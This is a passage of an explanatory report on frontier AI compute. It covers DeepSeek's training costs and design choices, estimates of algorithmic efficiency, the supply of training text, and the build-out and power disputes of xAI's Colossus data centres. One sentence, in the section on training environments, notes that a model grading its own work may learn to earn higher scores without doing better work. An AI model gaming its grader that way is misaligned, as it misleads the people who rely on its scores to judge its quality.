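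DeepSeek's stated cost of $5.576 million is easier to misread. It is the number of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and DeepSeek said it excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. Any failed runs during that research are also left out, although DeepSeek reports that the final run never had to go back to an earlier point. In post-training, DeepSeek also used outputs from its R1 series of reasoning models to teach the model to reason, but the 5,000 chip-hours listed for post-training, worth $10,000, do not cover R1's development.

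DeepSeek also trained the model on its own cluster, and a rental price is a poor guide to the cost of owning one. If each chip and its share of the server cost $30,000, an assumed round number, the cluster would have cost about $61 million. The chip-hours of one run also don't show how many chips DeepSeek had in total, since they would be the same if it had owned 20 times as many. Estimating the total requires knowing what DeepSeek bought, including any smuggled chips. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips rather than money.

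### How the design saved compute

Most of the reduction in arithmetic comes from a design called a mixture of experts. In an ordinary language model, every token passes through nearly all the parameters. DeepSeek instead divided the largest block of parameters in most layers into 257 small networks, or experts, according to the count in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025). One expert processes every token. A small gate scores the other 256 on how well they suit the token, picks the best eight and weights their outputs by their scores. Each token therefore uses about 0.4 billion of the 11.3 billion expert parameters in a layer.

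If the gate sends most tokens to a few experts, the chips holding the others sit idle. Earlier designs discouraged this by adding a penalty to the loss, which could make the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, a number that affects only whether the gate picks it, and after every training step lowered it for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. The experts are also spread across different machines, and sending tokens between them at first took about as long as the computation. DeepSeek limited each token to four machines and scheduled the work so that chips could compute and communicate at the same time.

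A network that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would need 18 times as many FLOP as DeepSeek-V3 to process the same text. The real saving is smaller, because such a network would perform better. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the gain from mixtures of experts at about twofold, based on earlier studies.

DeepSeek's second change, compressed attention memory, mainly saves memory when the finished model answers questions. A language model refers back to earlier tokens as it writes, so it stores two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, to avoid recalculating them. In a long conversation, this store can fill the chips' memory. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that earlier designs shrank the store by using fewer sets of keys and values, but the models performed worse. DeepSeek instead stores a short compressed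 vector for each token, along with a little position information, and reconstructs the keys and values from these.

DeepSeek also did most of its training arithmetic in the faster 8-bit format. Eight bits can represent only 256 values, and when software scales a group of numbers to fit that range, one very large number can push the rest close to zero. DeepSeek scaled numbers in small groups, so that an outlier would affect only the others in its group. It added up partial results at higher precision, because the chip's own sums had been off by nearly 2% in one test. It also kept sensitive parts, such as the gates, in 16- or 32-bit form. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

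Estimates of algorithmic efficiency count FLOP, so they include the gain from the mixture of experts but miss most of the gain from the other two changes. 8-bit arithmetic lets a chip do more FLOP per hour, and a smaller attention memory lets the same chips serve more users.

### From 3 to 60 times a year

The most cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (*Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2024). They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted Chinchilla's formula to them, with one addition that treats better methods as if they gave a model more parameters and more data each year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to 3, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate covers only pre-training.

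Their estimate assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* shows how this assumption can bias the result. If the developers with the best methods also do the largest runs, the formula attributes some of the gains from those methods to compute, and the estimate is too low. If the best methods go with small runs, the estimate is too high, and either error could be large.

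Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark scores instead of loss. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the gain from compute and b the quality of the methods. To estimate k they compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year.

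This estimate depends heavily on only 12 Llama models. The first two families imply that the compute needed falls by factors of 5 and 4 a year, while the third implies a factor of 20. The full range is 1 to 50. The 2025 study also left out distilled models, which learn partly from a larger model's outputs, because their training compute does not include the compute used to train the larger model.

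*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measures how fast the training compute needed to reach a given score falls after a model first reaches it. The scores come from an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, the post fits a line through the first model to reach that score and each later model that did so with less training compute than any before it. The median line falls by a factor of 16 a year. An average that gives more weight to the scores with better data falls by a factor of 57 a year, which the post rounds to 60.

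The full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* shows individual lines ranging from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. The steepest begins with Grok 3, whose level Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute. Anthropic already had more efficient methods, and xAI had made up for weaker ones with more chips, so the tenfold gap did not come from a week's improvement in methods. A critic suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result, but withdrew that objection because without them the weighted average drops to 44 times a year and the median stays at 16. The critic still considered the rate too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks. For one score level, the post forecast a 20-fold fall in the compute needed over the year to September 2026, and the critic's forecast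 implied about a 13-fold fall.

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls depend heavily on which earlier model DeepSeek-V3 is compared with. It came out 21 months after GPT-4, used about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute, and scored slightly higher on MMLU (88.5% against 86.4%), which implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 3 a year. It also used about a twelfth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier, and this implies a factor of more than 300 a year. Each estimate relies on a single pair of models, and GPT-4's compute is very uncertain.

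### Why catching up is cheaper

MIRI's rates are higher partly because they include post-training, which the 2024 estimate leaves out, and distillation, which the 2025 study tried to exclude. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an early example of distillation, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of the compute. Counting only DistilBERT's compute makes this look like a more than 30-fold gain in efficiency, even though the distillation required training BERT first.

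Epoch also points out that distillation does not let a developer surpass the best existing models with the same compute. A project trying to match existing models can therefore expect the compute it needs to fall at a rate closer to MIRI's than a project trying to lead can. DeepSeek-V3's post-training also benefited from distillation, though DeepSeek had built the teacher model, R1, itself.

Reasoning models can also make training look more efficient by shifting some of the compute to answering questions. The MIRI post checks its result against two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to needing about 40 times less training compute each year. But the newer model writes much longer answers and costs more to run, despite being smaller.

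Several sources give figures close to the lower estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) quotes 2 to 6 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the 8-month halving with a guess of about 4 times a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of 3 times a year from the falling prices of open models. The best guess in Epoch's review is higher, at 10 times a year once post-training is included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The review's writer, who also led the 2024 and 2025 studies, admits that the guess might change from one day to the next.

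### Whether the gains depend on scale

All these rates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every size of training run. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing modern features from a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, whereas the 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

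They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute at the weaker of two performance levels and about a 29th at the stronger one, so its advantage grew with the size of the training run. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold saving from transformers. Chinchilla's way of dividing compute multiplies the saving by 3.7 and everything else by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

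Measured progress could therefore come largely from using a few old inventions in ever larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which developers keep enlarging mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency of these models rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A project that already uses transformers cannot gain from switching to them again, so rates measured from 2012 may overstate the progress it can expect.

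The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result for 2023 extrapolates the trend over five orders of magnitude. The switch to transformers also cannot explain MIRI's rates, because that comparison begins in 2023, years after developers had adopted transformers. Data probably explains part of the difference. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models on combinations of public model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and the newer designs reduced it 3.7-fold.

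Changing both together cut the compute needed by a factor of only 1.57 a year, well below the 2024 estimate. Patel and Han warn that their models were too small to show gains that appear only at scale. Careful selection of text may help small models most, since large ones can also learn from lower-quality material. Patel and Han also argue that many advances in design were valuable because they made larger training runs possible, a benefit that a measure of compute saved at a fixed size does not count.

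*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large runs but offers another explanation: researchers found methods suited to growing compute because their compute was growing. Developers who cannot get more chips may look for different methods. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek's later account of the model's design, describes how the company fitted each decision to the limits of its hardware.

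### What 10,000 chips could match

Suppose a project has 10,000 H100-equivalents, which need about 14 megawatts, and runs them for 100 days at 40% utilization. It can perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than GPT-4's estimated total but a 14.5th of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP estimated for Grok 4. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor r each year, the project can match the larger run after t years, where

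t = ln(14.5) / ln(r).

| Source of the rate | Fall per year | Years to match a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57× | 5.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1× | 3.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 2.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1.5 |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 1.0 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 0.7 |

The difference between one year and six comes entirely from the choice of rate. The shorter times apply to a project that can learn from the outputs of existing models and has the staff and know-how to use the best published methods.

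Better hardware shortens the wait further if the project has a fixed budget instead of a fixed number of H100-equivalents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.3 times a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from better methods, this cuts the wait from 2.4 years to 2.0. The paper concludes that inspectors who want to detect training to a given level of ability must either monitor more compute each year or monitor a large amount from the start.

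### The leaders move on too

The usual reply is that the leading developers have the same methods and more chips. If everyone gains threefold a year from better methods and the leaders' runs also grow fivefold a year, the project with 10,000 chips will match Grok 4 after 2.4 years. By then the leaders' runs will be 50 times the size of Grok 4's. After five years the project will be where the leaders were after one year, four years behind them. If the leaders' runs stop growing, it will stay 2.4 years behind.

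Whether this reply is reassuring depends on the danger. A project that seeks a decisive military advantage has to overtake its rivals, and needing less compute does not help it do that if its rivals also need less. But some abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, are dangerous even when better models exist elsewhere. As the compute needed for such an ability falls, more and smaller projects can achieve it.

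Leaders may also keep their best methods secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) predicts that developers with less compute will catch up in the long run as efficiency gains spread, but says secrecy could slow this considerably. DeepSeek, by contrast, published both its methods and the finished model, so another developer could use DeepSeek-V3 without training anything.

Open models, which anyone can download, have stayed close behind the leading models on benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3 appeared six months after the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two months after the second. DeepSeek also seemed to catch up with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months while using less training compute. Epoch AI thinks this is less surprising if methods improve several-fold a year and DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation. Other developers can stay this close only while the leaders release models for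 them to learn from.

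## The supply of human-written text

Under the Chinchilla balance of data and model size, larger training runs need more text as well as more chips. Epoch AI estimates that text on the web grows by no more than 10% a year, and has twice projected when developers would run short of text.

### Counting the web

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) forecast that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. It estimated the high-quality stock at about 10 trillion tokens, half from the web and half from curated collections such as books and scientific papers.

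The revised paper, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised in 2024), starts from the size of Google's index:

tokens = pages × bytes of text per page ÷ bytes per token

At 7,000 bytes per page and 4 bytes per token, 250 billion web pages contain about 440 trillion tokens. All three numbers are uncertain, and a simulation that used a range for each gave a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. A separate estimate, based on the amount of text that internet users upload, gives 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including pages that search engines cannot reach.

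Much of this text is of little use for training. Villalobos and colleagues assume that developers can use 10–40% of it after removing duplicates. In one experiment they rely on, the best results came from using a tenth of a web archive. They then multiply the stock by up to five, because a model can learn from the same text more than once. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revision, puts the "effective stock" at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A quarter of 510 trillion tokens, used two or three times, comes to roughly 300 trillion.

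Training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. The researchers combined that trend with a projection from compute and expected training sets to match the effective stock in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. A training run of that size would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times the estimate for Grok 4. Developers would reach that point sooner if they trained smaller models on more text, which makes the finished model cheaper to run. The projected date is 2027 at five times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, and 2025 at 100 times.

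The 2022 forecast for high-quality text failed because its estimate of 10 trillion tokens was too low. Epoch AI explains that carefully filtered web text proved at least as good as curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold, and that training on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of two to five. The estimated supply grew about 30-fold in two years, mostly because researchers had learned to use more of the existing text. The 2028 date could move for the same reason.

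### Published token counts

Developers of open models often publish how many tokens they trained on. The newer counts below come from three reports by developers, *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026), and from two articles, *Alibaba expands Qwen3 family with 1 trillion parameter Max* and *GLM-5*.

| Model | Release | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 14.8 trillion |
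| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 15.6 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion |
| Qwen3-Max (not open) | 2025 | 36 trillion |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 28.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion |

These counts are not quite comparable. Motif's tokenizer can merge several words into one token, so its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with the other tokenizers its developers compared. The totals may also include repeated or model-written text.

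If training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year from Llama's total in 2024, the largest would have reached about 90 trillion tokens by 2026. The largest in the table is 36 trillion, about an eighth of the effective stock, so the total supply of text has probably not held these models back. A shortage of chips more likely explains the slower growth. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, so its pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4.

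The American companies with the most chips rarely publish token counts. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run that spent all of Grok 4's training compute on pre-training would use about 41 trillion tokens, well within the effective stock of human-written text. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size in Epoch's 2030 forecast, would use about 820 trillion, nearly three times that stock. The forecast has enough data for such a run only because it also includes images and video.

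Some kinds of text are already scarce. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives high-quality code, mathematics, medical text and languages other than English as examples. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reports that filtering one large web collection leaves only about 100 million tokens for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian.

### Reading the same text again

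Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to measure what repetition is worth. Their largest model finished with a loss only 0.5% higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion. They summarized the results in a formula for effective data, D′, the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful:

D′ = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

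Training on the same text four times is as useful as training once on 3.7 times as much different text. Sixteen passes are equivalent to about 10.5 times as much text, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16 times as much. The developer still pays for the compute used in every pass, so making up for missing text with repetition takes more chips or more time.

Later work is less encouraging about repeating text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) directly compared training runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text. A second pass was worth 87–102% as much as new text. At about 20 training tokens per parameter, however, repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones, on average, after four or five passes, compared with about 25 under the 2023 formula. About a quarter of the repeated runs that could be checked ended with a higher loss than a single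 pass over the same text, an outcome the 2023 formula cannot represent.

It is unclear which result holds for frontier models. The models in the main 2026 experiment had at most 361 million parameters, and the two studies used different text and training methods. With the amount of text fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion, which could hurt the largest developers. The best number barely changed when the text grew along with the model. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025), a mathematical study of a much simpler kind of model with some tests on language models, also finds that the number of passes that are nearly as useful as new text depends on the dataset's size and make-up.

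Diffusion language models may learn more than ordinary models from each pass over the same text. They learn to fill in hidden words throughout a passage, while ordinary models predict only the next token. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that the advantage on repeated text is substantial.

Developers can also train a bigger network on the same text. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two models trained on similar amounts of text, 32 trillion tokens for the smaller and 33 trillion for the larger, which has 5.6 times as many parameters. Before post-training, the larger model correctly answered 55% of the questions on a test of factual knowledge, and the smaller one 30%. Epoch AI estimates that enlarging models without adding text could bring gains equivalent to using up to 100 times more compute before the gains level off.

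### Text that models write

Models could easily produce enough text to replace the web. OpenAI's models were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But if each model is trained on the output of the last, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic, a failure that researchers call model collapse. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing in human text or using more varied data reduced the problem.

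Model-written pages also get into the web text that developers collect. DeepSeek filtered automatically generated and templated pages out of its data for DeepSeek-V4 to reduce the risk of model collapse. As these pages multiply, the size of the web becomes a worse guide to the supply of useful text.

Rewriting human text is safer than generating text from nothing, because the facts come from the original. *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025) describes how Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, used a model to reword knowledge and mathematics texts. In Moonshot's own comparison, a model trained once on each of ten rewritten versions answered about 29% of short factual questions correctly, compared with 24% for a model trained ten times on the original text. Rewriting gets more out of existing text, but it cannot supply facts that nobody wrote down.

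Models learn best from their own output when a program can check it. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems entirely from generated examples. Villalobos and colleagues doubted in 2024 that this success would carry over to ordinary language, where answers are harder to verify.

### Tasks in place of text

Reinforcement learning turns problems whose solutions can be checked into training material. For each problem, the developer builds an environment with a task, software the model can act in, and a way to score the result. A programming environment might contain a faulty program and a set of tests that the repaired version must pass. The model generates its own attempts, so the developer needs working environments and a lot of compute but little new text.

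Developers now build training environments on a large scale, partly using models. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 in both real and synthetic environments. For Kimi K3, released in July 2026, it trained nine specialist models by reinforcement learning and then trained one model to imitate them all, according to the notes *Kimi K3* by Diogenes / Oratis. Moonshot also published the platform that ran the isolated virtual computers used for this training.

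DeepSeek has extended the approach to tasks that no simple program can check. For DeepSeek-V4, it wrote scoring guides for these tasks and had the model grade its own attempts, while also training it to grade better. DeepSeek reports that this needed only a small set of human judgements, and estimates that the finished model trails the best closed models in reasoning by about three to six months. These are the company's own assessments, and a model that grades itself may learn to earn higher scores without doing better work.

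Text still matters for models trained in environments. Cursor, which makes programming software, built its Composer 2 model by training Kimi K2.5 further, first on mostly code and then with reinforcement learning. It tested the first step on a smaller model, using three amounts of compute. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that more training on code led to better results from the reinforcement learning that followed. A developer short of good text in some field may therefore also get less from its environments.

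### What outsiders can see

Website owners can see crawlers, the programs that collect pages, in their logs. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, reported that Anthropic's crawler fetched 38,000 pages for every visitor Anthropic sent back, according to *The Data Wall*, an unsigned online guide that is careless with Epoch's forecast. These logs can identify a company that labels its crawler, but they don't show what the company did with the text. Not every developer has to crawl, because the raw archive of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, holds at least 100 trillion tokens, according to the blog Educating Silicon.

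Licensing deals become public when one side has a reason to announce them. Reddit, for example, told investors about its data contracts in early 2024 as it prepared to sell shares. Lawsuits reveal more, but they do so later. In 2025 a federal judge in California found that Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated books in 2021 and 2022. Outsiders could establish this only because authors had sued.

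If developers had to replace web text with writing by hired workers, the hiring would be conspicuous. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Real projects need far fewer people because they hire them to write examples and judge answers, and DeepSeek's use of self-grading suggests that the number could fall further.

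A developer that copies a rival's model by collecting its answers leaves records with the rival. The rival can count the queries and perhaps trace the accounts, though its logs cover only the models it serves itself. Other outsiders learn of the copying only if the rival tells them. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy its models this way.

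Data is a much weaker sign of a large project than hardware. At 4 bytes per token, the 33 trillion tokens behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro occupy about 130 terabytes, which fits on a handful of large hard drives, while the chips for a frontier run need a building and many megawatts of power. Knowing exactly how much text a developer held would not reveal the size of its training run. DeepSeek's two models used nearly the same amount of text, yet the larger took almost four times the compute, and repeating text or using reinforcement learning would make the amount of text an even poorer guide to compute. Crawler logs, contracts and court records are more useful as evidence of purpose. Unlike a satellite image of a data centre, they can show that a company is gathering material to train a model.

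## xAI's Colossus, and how fast one large site can be built and powered

Colossus, a pair of data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how fast one company can assemble the chips and electricity for frontier models. Elon Musk's xAI had chips running at the first site less than four months after work began. A full grid connection took about a year and a half, so xAI brought in gas turbines. Much of what outsiders know about the project comes from the legal fight over those turbines.

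### From an empty factory to 946 megawatts

xAI put the first data centre in a former Electrolux factory. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) dates the start of work to 24 April 2024, when a new road appeared on the site. By 11 August about 25,000 H100-equivalents were running, and three weeks later there were 100,000. In February 2025 the total reached 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, a version of the same chip with more memory.

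That made Colossus the most powerful AI supercomputer known in March 2025, according to Pilz, Sanders and colleagues in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). They estimate that it needed 300 MW, as much as 250,000 American households, and that its hardware cost $7 billion. Epoch's figure for its capital cost at about the same date is $10.5 billion. The two estimates are compatible, because Pilz and colleagues exclude buildings and power plants and expect their hardware costs to be accurate only to within a factor of 3.

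Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) tracks xAI's second site from February 2025, when the company began clearing land beside an existing building. The first 110,000 chips, a newer Nvidia type, were online by October. Another 110,000 were online by April 2026, and by mid-June xAI had doubled the total to about 440,000.

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents | IT power | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 139 MW | $5.3 billion |
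| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 278 MW | $10.5 billion |
| July 2025 | Colossus 1 | 276,000 | 340 MW | $12.9 billion |
| October 2025 | Colossus 2 | 278,000 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | Colossus 2 | 556,000 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| February 2027 (projected) | Colossus 2 | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion |

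Epoch AI's estimate of Colossus 2's IT power, the electricity its computers can draw excluding cooling, was still 946 MW in November 2026. By then Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had passed it with 1,037 MW, according to Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so this ranking could easily be wrong. By Epoch's figures, Colossus 2 still has much more computing power because its chips do more computation per watt.

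Part of xAI's speed came from using existing buildings. When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes that a data centre starts operating about 150 days after its roof is finished. Colossus 1 already had a roof, and xAI went from the first visible work to running chips in 109 days.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, wrote that xAI had built in six months at Colossus 2 what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months elsewhere. Epoch's dates suggest that the six months covers the cooling equipment, since the first chips came online nearly eight months after land clearing began. Eight months is still quick compared with other projects. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a typical large American project takes 24 months from approval to running chips, and a German one 42. The fastest comparable case in the paper,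 the first 147 MW of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, took 13 months. The slowest, a 100 MW data centre in Mumbai, took the American company Colt six years from buying the land.

### Why power took longer than chips

Chips arrive ready to install, but a large grid connection needs a substation to lower the voltage of the incoming supply, and often new lines or power plants elsewhere on the network. According to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy-project tracking firm Cleanview, utilities told Musk's team that connecting the first group of chips would take years. xAI brought in mobile gas generators in June 2024 instead.

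In May 2025, Colossus 1 was getting 150 MW from the grid and xAI had asked for another 150 MW, according to a document from the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water. The computers alone could already draw about 278 MW. Gas turbines supplied the difference, and campaigners' aerial photographs showed 35 of them on the site at the peak.

xAI also took over part of the utility's work. *The Factory That Changed Everything*, an article on the newsletter platform Substack, reports that xAI built its own substation twice, for $24 million each, and finished in 97 days what the utility would have needed 12 to 18 months to do. Having a substation did not mean having power, though. In Epoch AI's images, one substation looked complete in September 2025 but had no visible connection to the building. The connecting cables appear in an image from February 2026. Cleanview believes the site now has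 its full 300 MW from the grid. xAI has removed most of the turbines and kept 12, which can supply about 198 MW.

Batteries, unlike the turbines, only store power. They can discharge when demand jumps and recharge when it falls. Cleanview counts 119 large Tesla batteries at Colossus 1, with an output of about 120 MW. The Next Web reports that xAI spent $697 million on such batteries over two years to manage peak loads at its data centres.

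Colossus 2 had no grid power in May 2026, and only a small gas pipe served the building. Opposition to turbines had been growing in Memphis, so in July 2025 xAI bought a former power plant six miles away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi regulators let it run turbines for a year without a permit, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. The first seven could generate about 245 MW. By mid-May 2026, Cleanview had counted 59 turbines with a total capacity of about 1.3 GW.

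That was almost exactly what the site needed. For a company like xAI, Epoch by default adds 40% to IT power for cooling and other losses, which brings 946 MW to about 1.3 GW. On those figures, the site could run at full load only if nearly every turbine worked. Data centres' average draw is usually 60–80% of their capacity, which would leave some room for repairs.

### Counting turbines from outside

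Nobody was hiding Colossus, since Musk announced chip counts himself and local officials welcomed the investment. Outsiders still had to combine several kinds of evidence to learn how much electrical power it had, and some of the counts were badly out of date when they were published.

The turbines at xAI's site differed from those it had permits to install. Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility gets halfway* reports that Shelby County, which includes Memphis, granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025. Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines in March 2026, with a total capacity of 1.2 GW. Two months later, according to Cleanview, xAI had installed none of them, and all 59 turbines on the site were temporary machines outside that permit. Their total capacity was close to the permitted 1.2 GW, so an analyst who relied on the permit would have estimated the capacity fairly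 accurately but misidentified the equipment.

Campaigners supplied some of the best evidence of which turbines were running. The Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the civil rights organization NAACP, paid for aerial and thermal images of Colossus 1 in 2025. The thermal images showed that most of the turbines were hot, a sign that they were running. A flight on 15 June found 26 turbines still there, three of them new, even though half were supposedly being removed. Total capacity had hardly changed, according to BOOM's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued For Operating Gas Turbines Without Permits*.

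The number of turbines in Southaven grew faster than campaigners could track. The NAACP sued on 14 April 2026, alleging that at least 27 turbines, with at least 495 MW of capacity, had been on site a week earlier. Cleanview says the groups believed there were 33. The state regulator then confirmed 46. Gizmodo reported that xAI had added 19 turbines between late March and early May, which matches the difference between 27 and 46. The plaintiffs' first count was therefore probably correct, but it was out of date within weeks.

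Pollution estimates have the same problem. The complaint puts the plant's potential emissions at about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026) gives more than 5,000 tons and 47 tons. Much of the difference may come from turbines being added. Both sets are the campaigners' estimates of what the turbines could emit, and no court has ruled on them. Residents have reason to worry, because an asthma charity named Memphis the country's "asthma capital" in 2024, according to International Business Times' *xAI's Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines*.

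xAI merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, and the most precise chip counts came from the filing SpaceX made when it prepared to sell shares to the public. The filing listed the chips and megawatts at Colossus 2, which add up to about 830 MW for the servers. Epoch AI checked the figures against the site's cooling equipment, which could support about 850 MW of computers, and its turbines, which could support about 900 MW. Cleanview estimates that the site has roughly 550,000 chips, compared with 440,000 in the filing.

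None of this evidence would have revealed who was using the chips. In May 2026 Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, and Epoch assumes that Anthropic took over the site by the start of June. An image from 15 June showed no major changes since February. Outsiders knew about the change of user because the companies announced it.

A picture of Colossus 2 could mislead anyone looking for its power supply. SemiAnalysis noted that an image of the data centre showed neither a substation nor turbines, because the power plant was in another state. xAI, which had no interest in secrecy, had separated the project's two most recognizable parts to find a friendlier regulator.

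### The fight over the turbines

The main legal dispute is whether a turbine on a trailer counts as mobile. In July 2025, Mississippi's regulator accepted that xAI's turbines were mobile and temporary, and so needed no permit for their first year. The NAACP argues that a power plant running day and night needs a permit. On 30 October 2026, federal judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's position and let the lawsuit continue. The US Justice Department had asked the court to dismiss the case because Colossus 2 supports national security work, but the court also rejected that request.

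In May 2026 the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut down the turbines, and xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. The judge had not decided on the request when she issued her October ruling. In August xAI said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted plant, which could take at least a year. Campaigners are also challenging the permit for the permanent turbines. According to Insider.gr's *Μισισιπής*, their lawyers say government emails show that officials rushed the process under pressure from the company.

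xAI therefore gained its speed partly by starting before it had settled the legal questions. A judge could still take away the power supply of a site that cost an estimated $35.8 billion. Few developers would want to depend on the same gamble, and regulators elsewhere may be less willing to allow it.

### The record for one site

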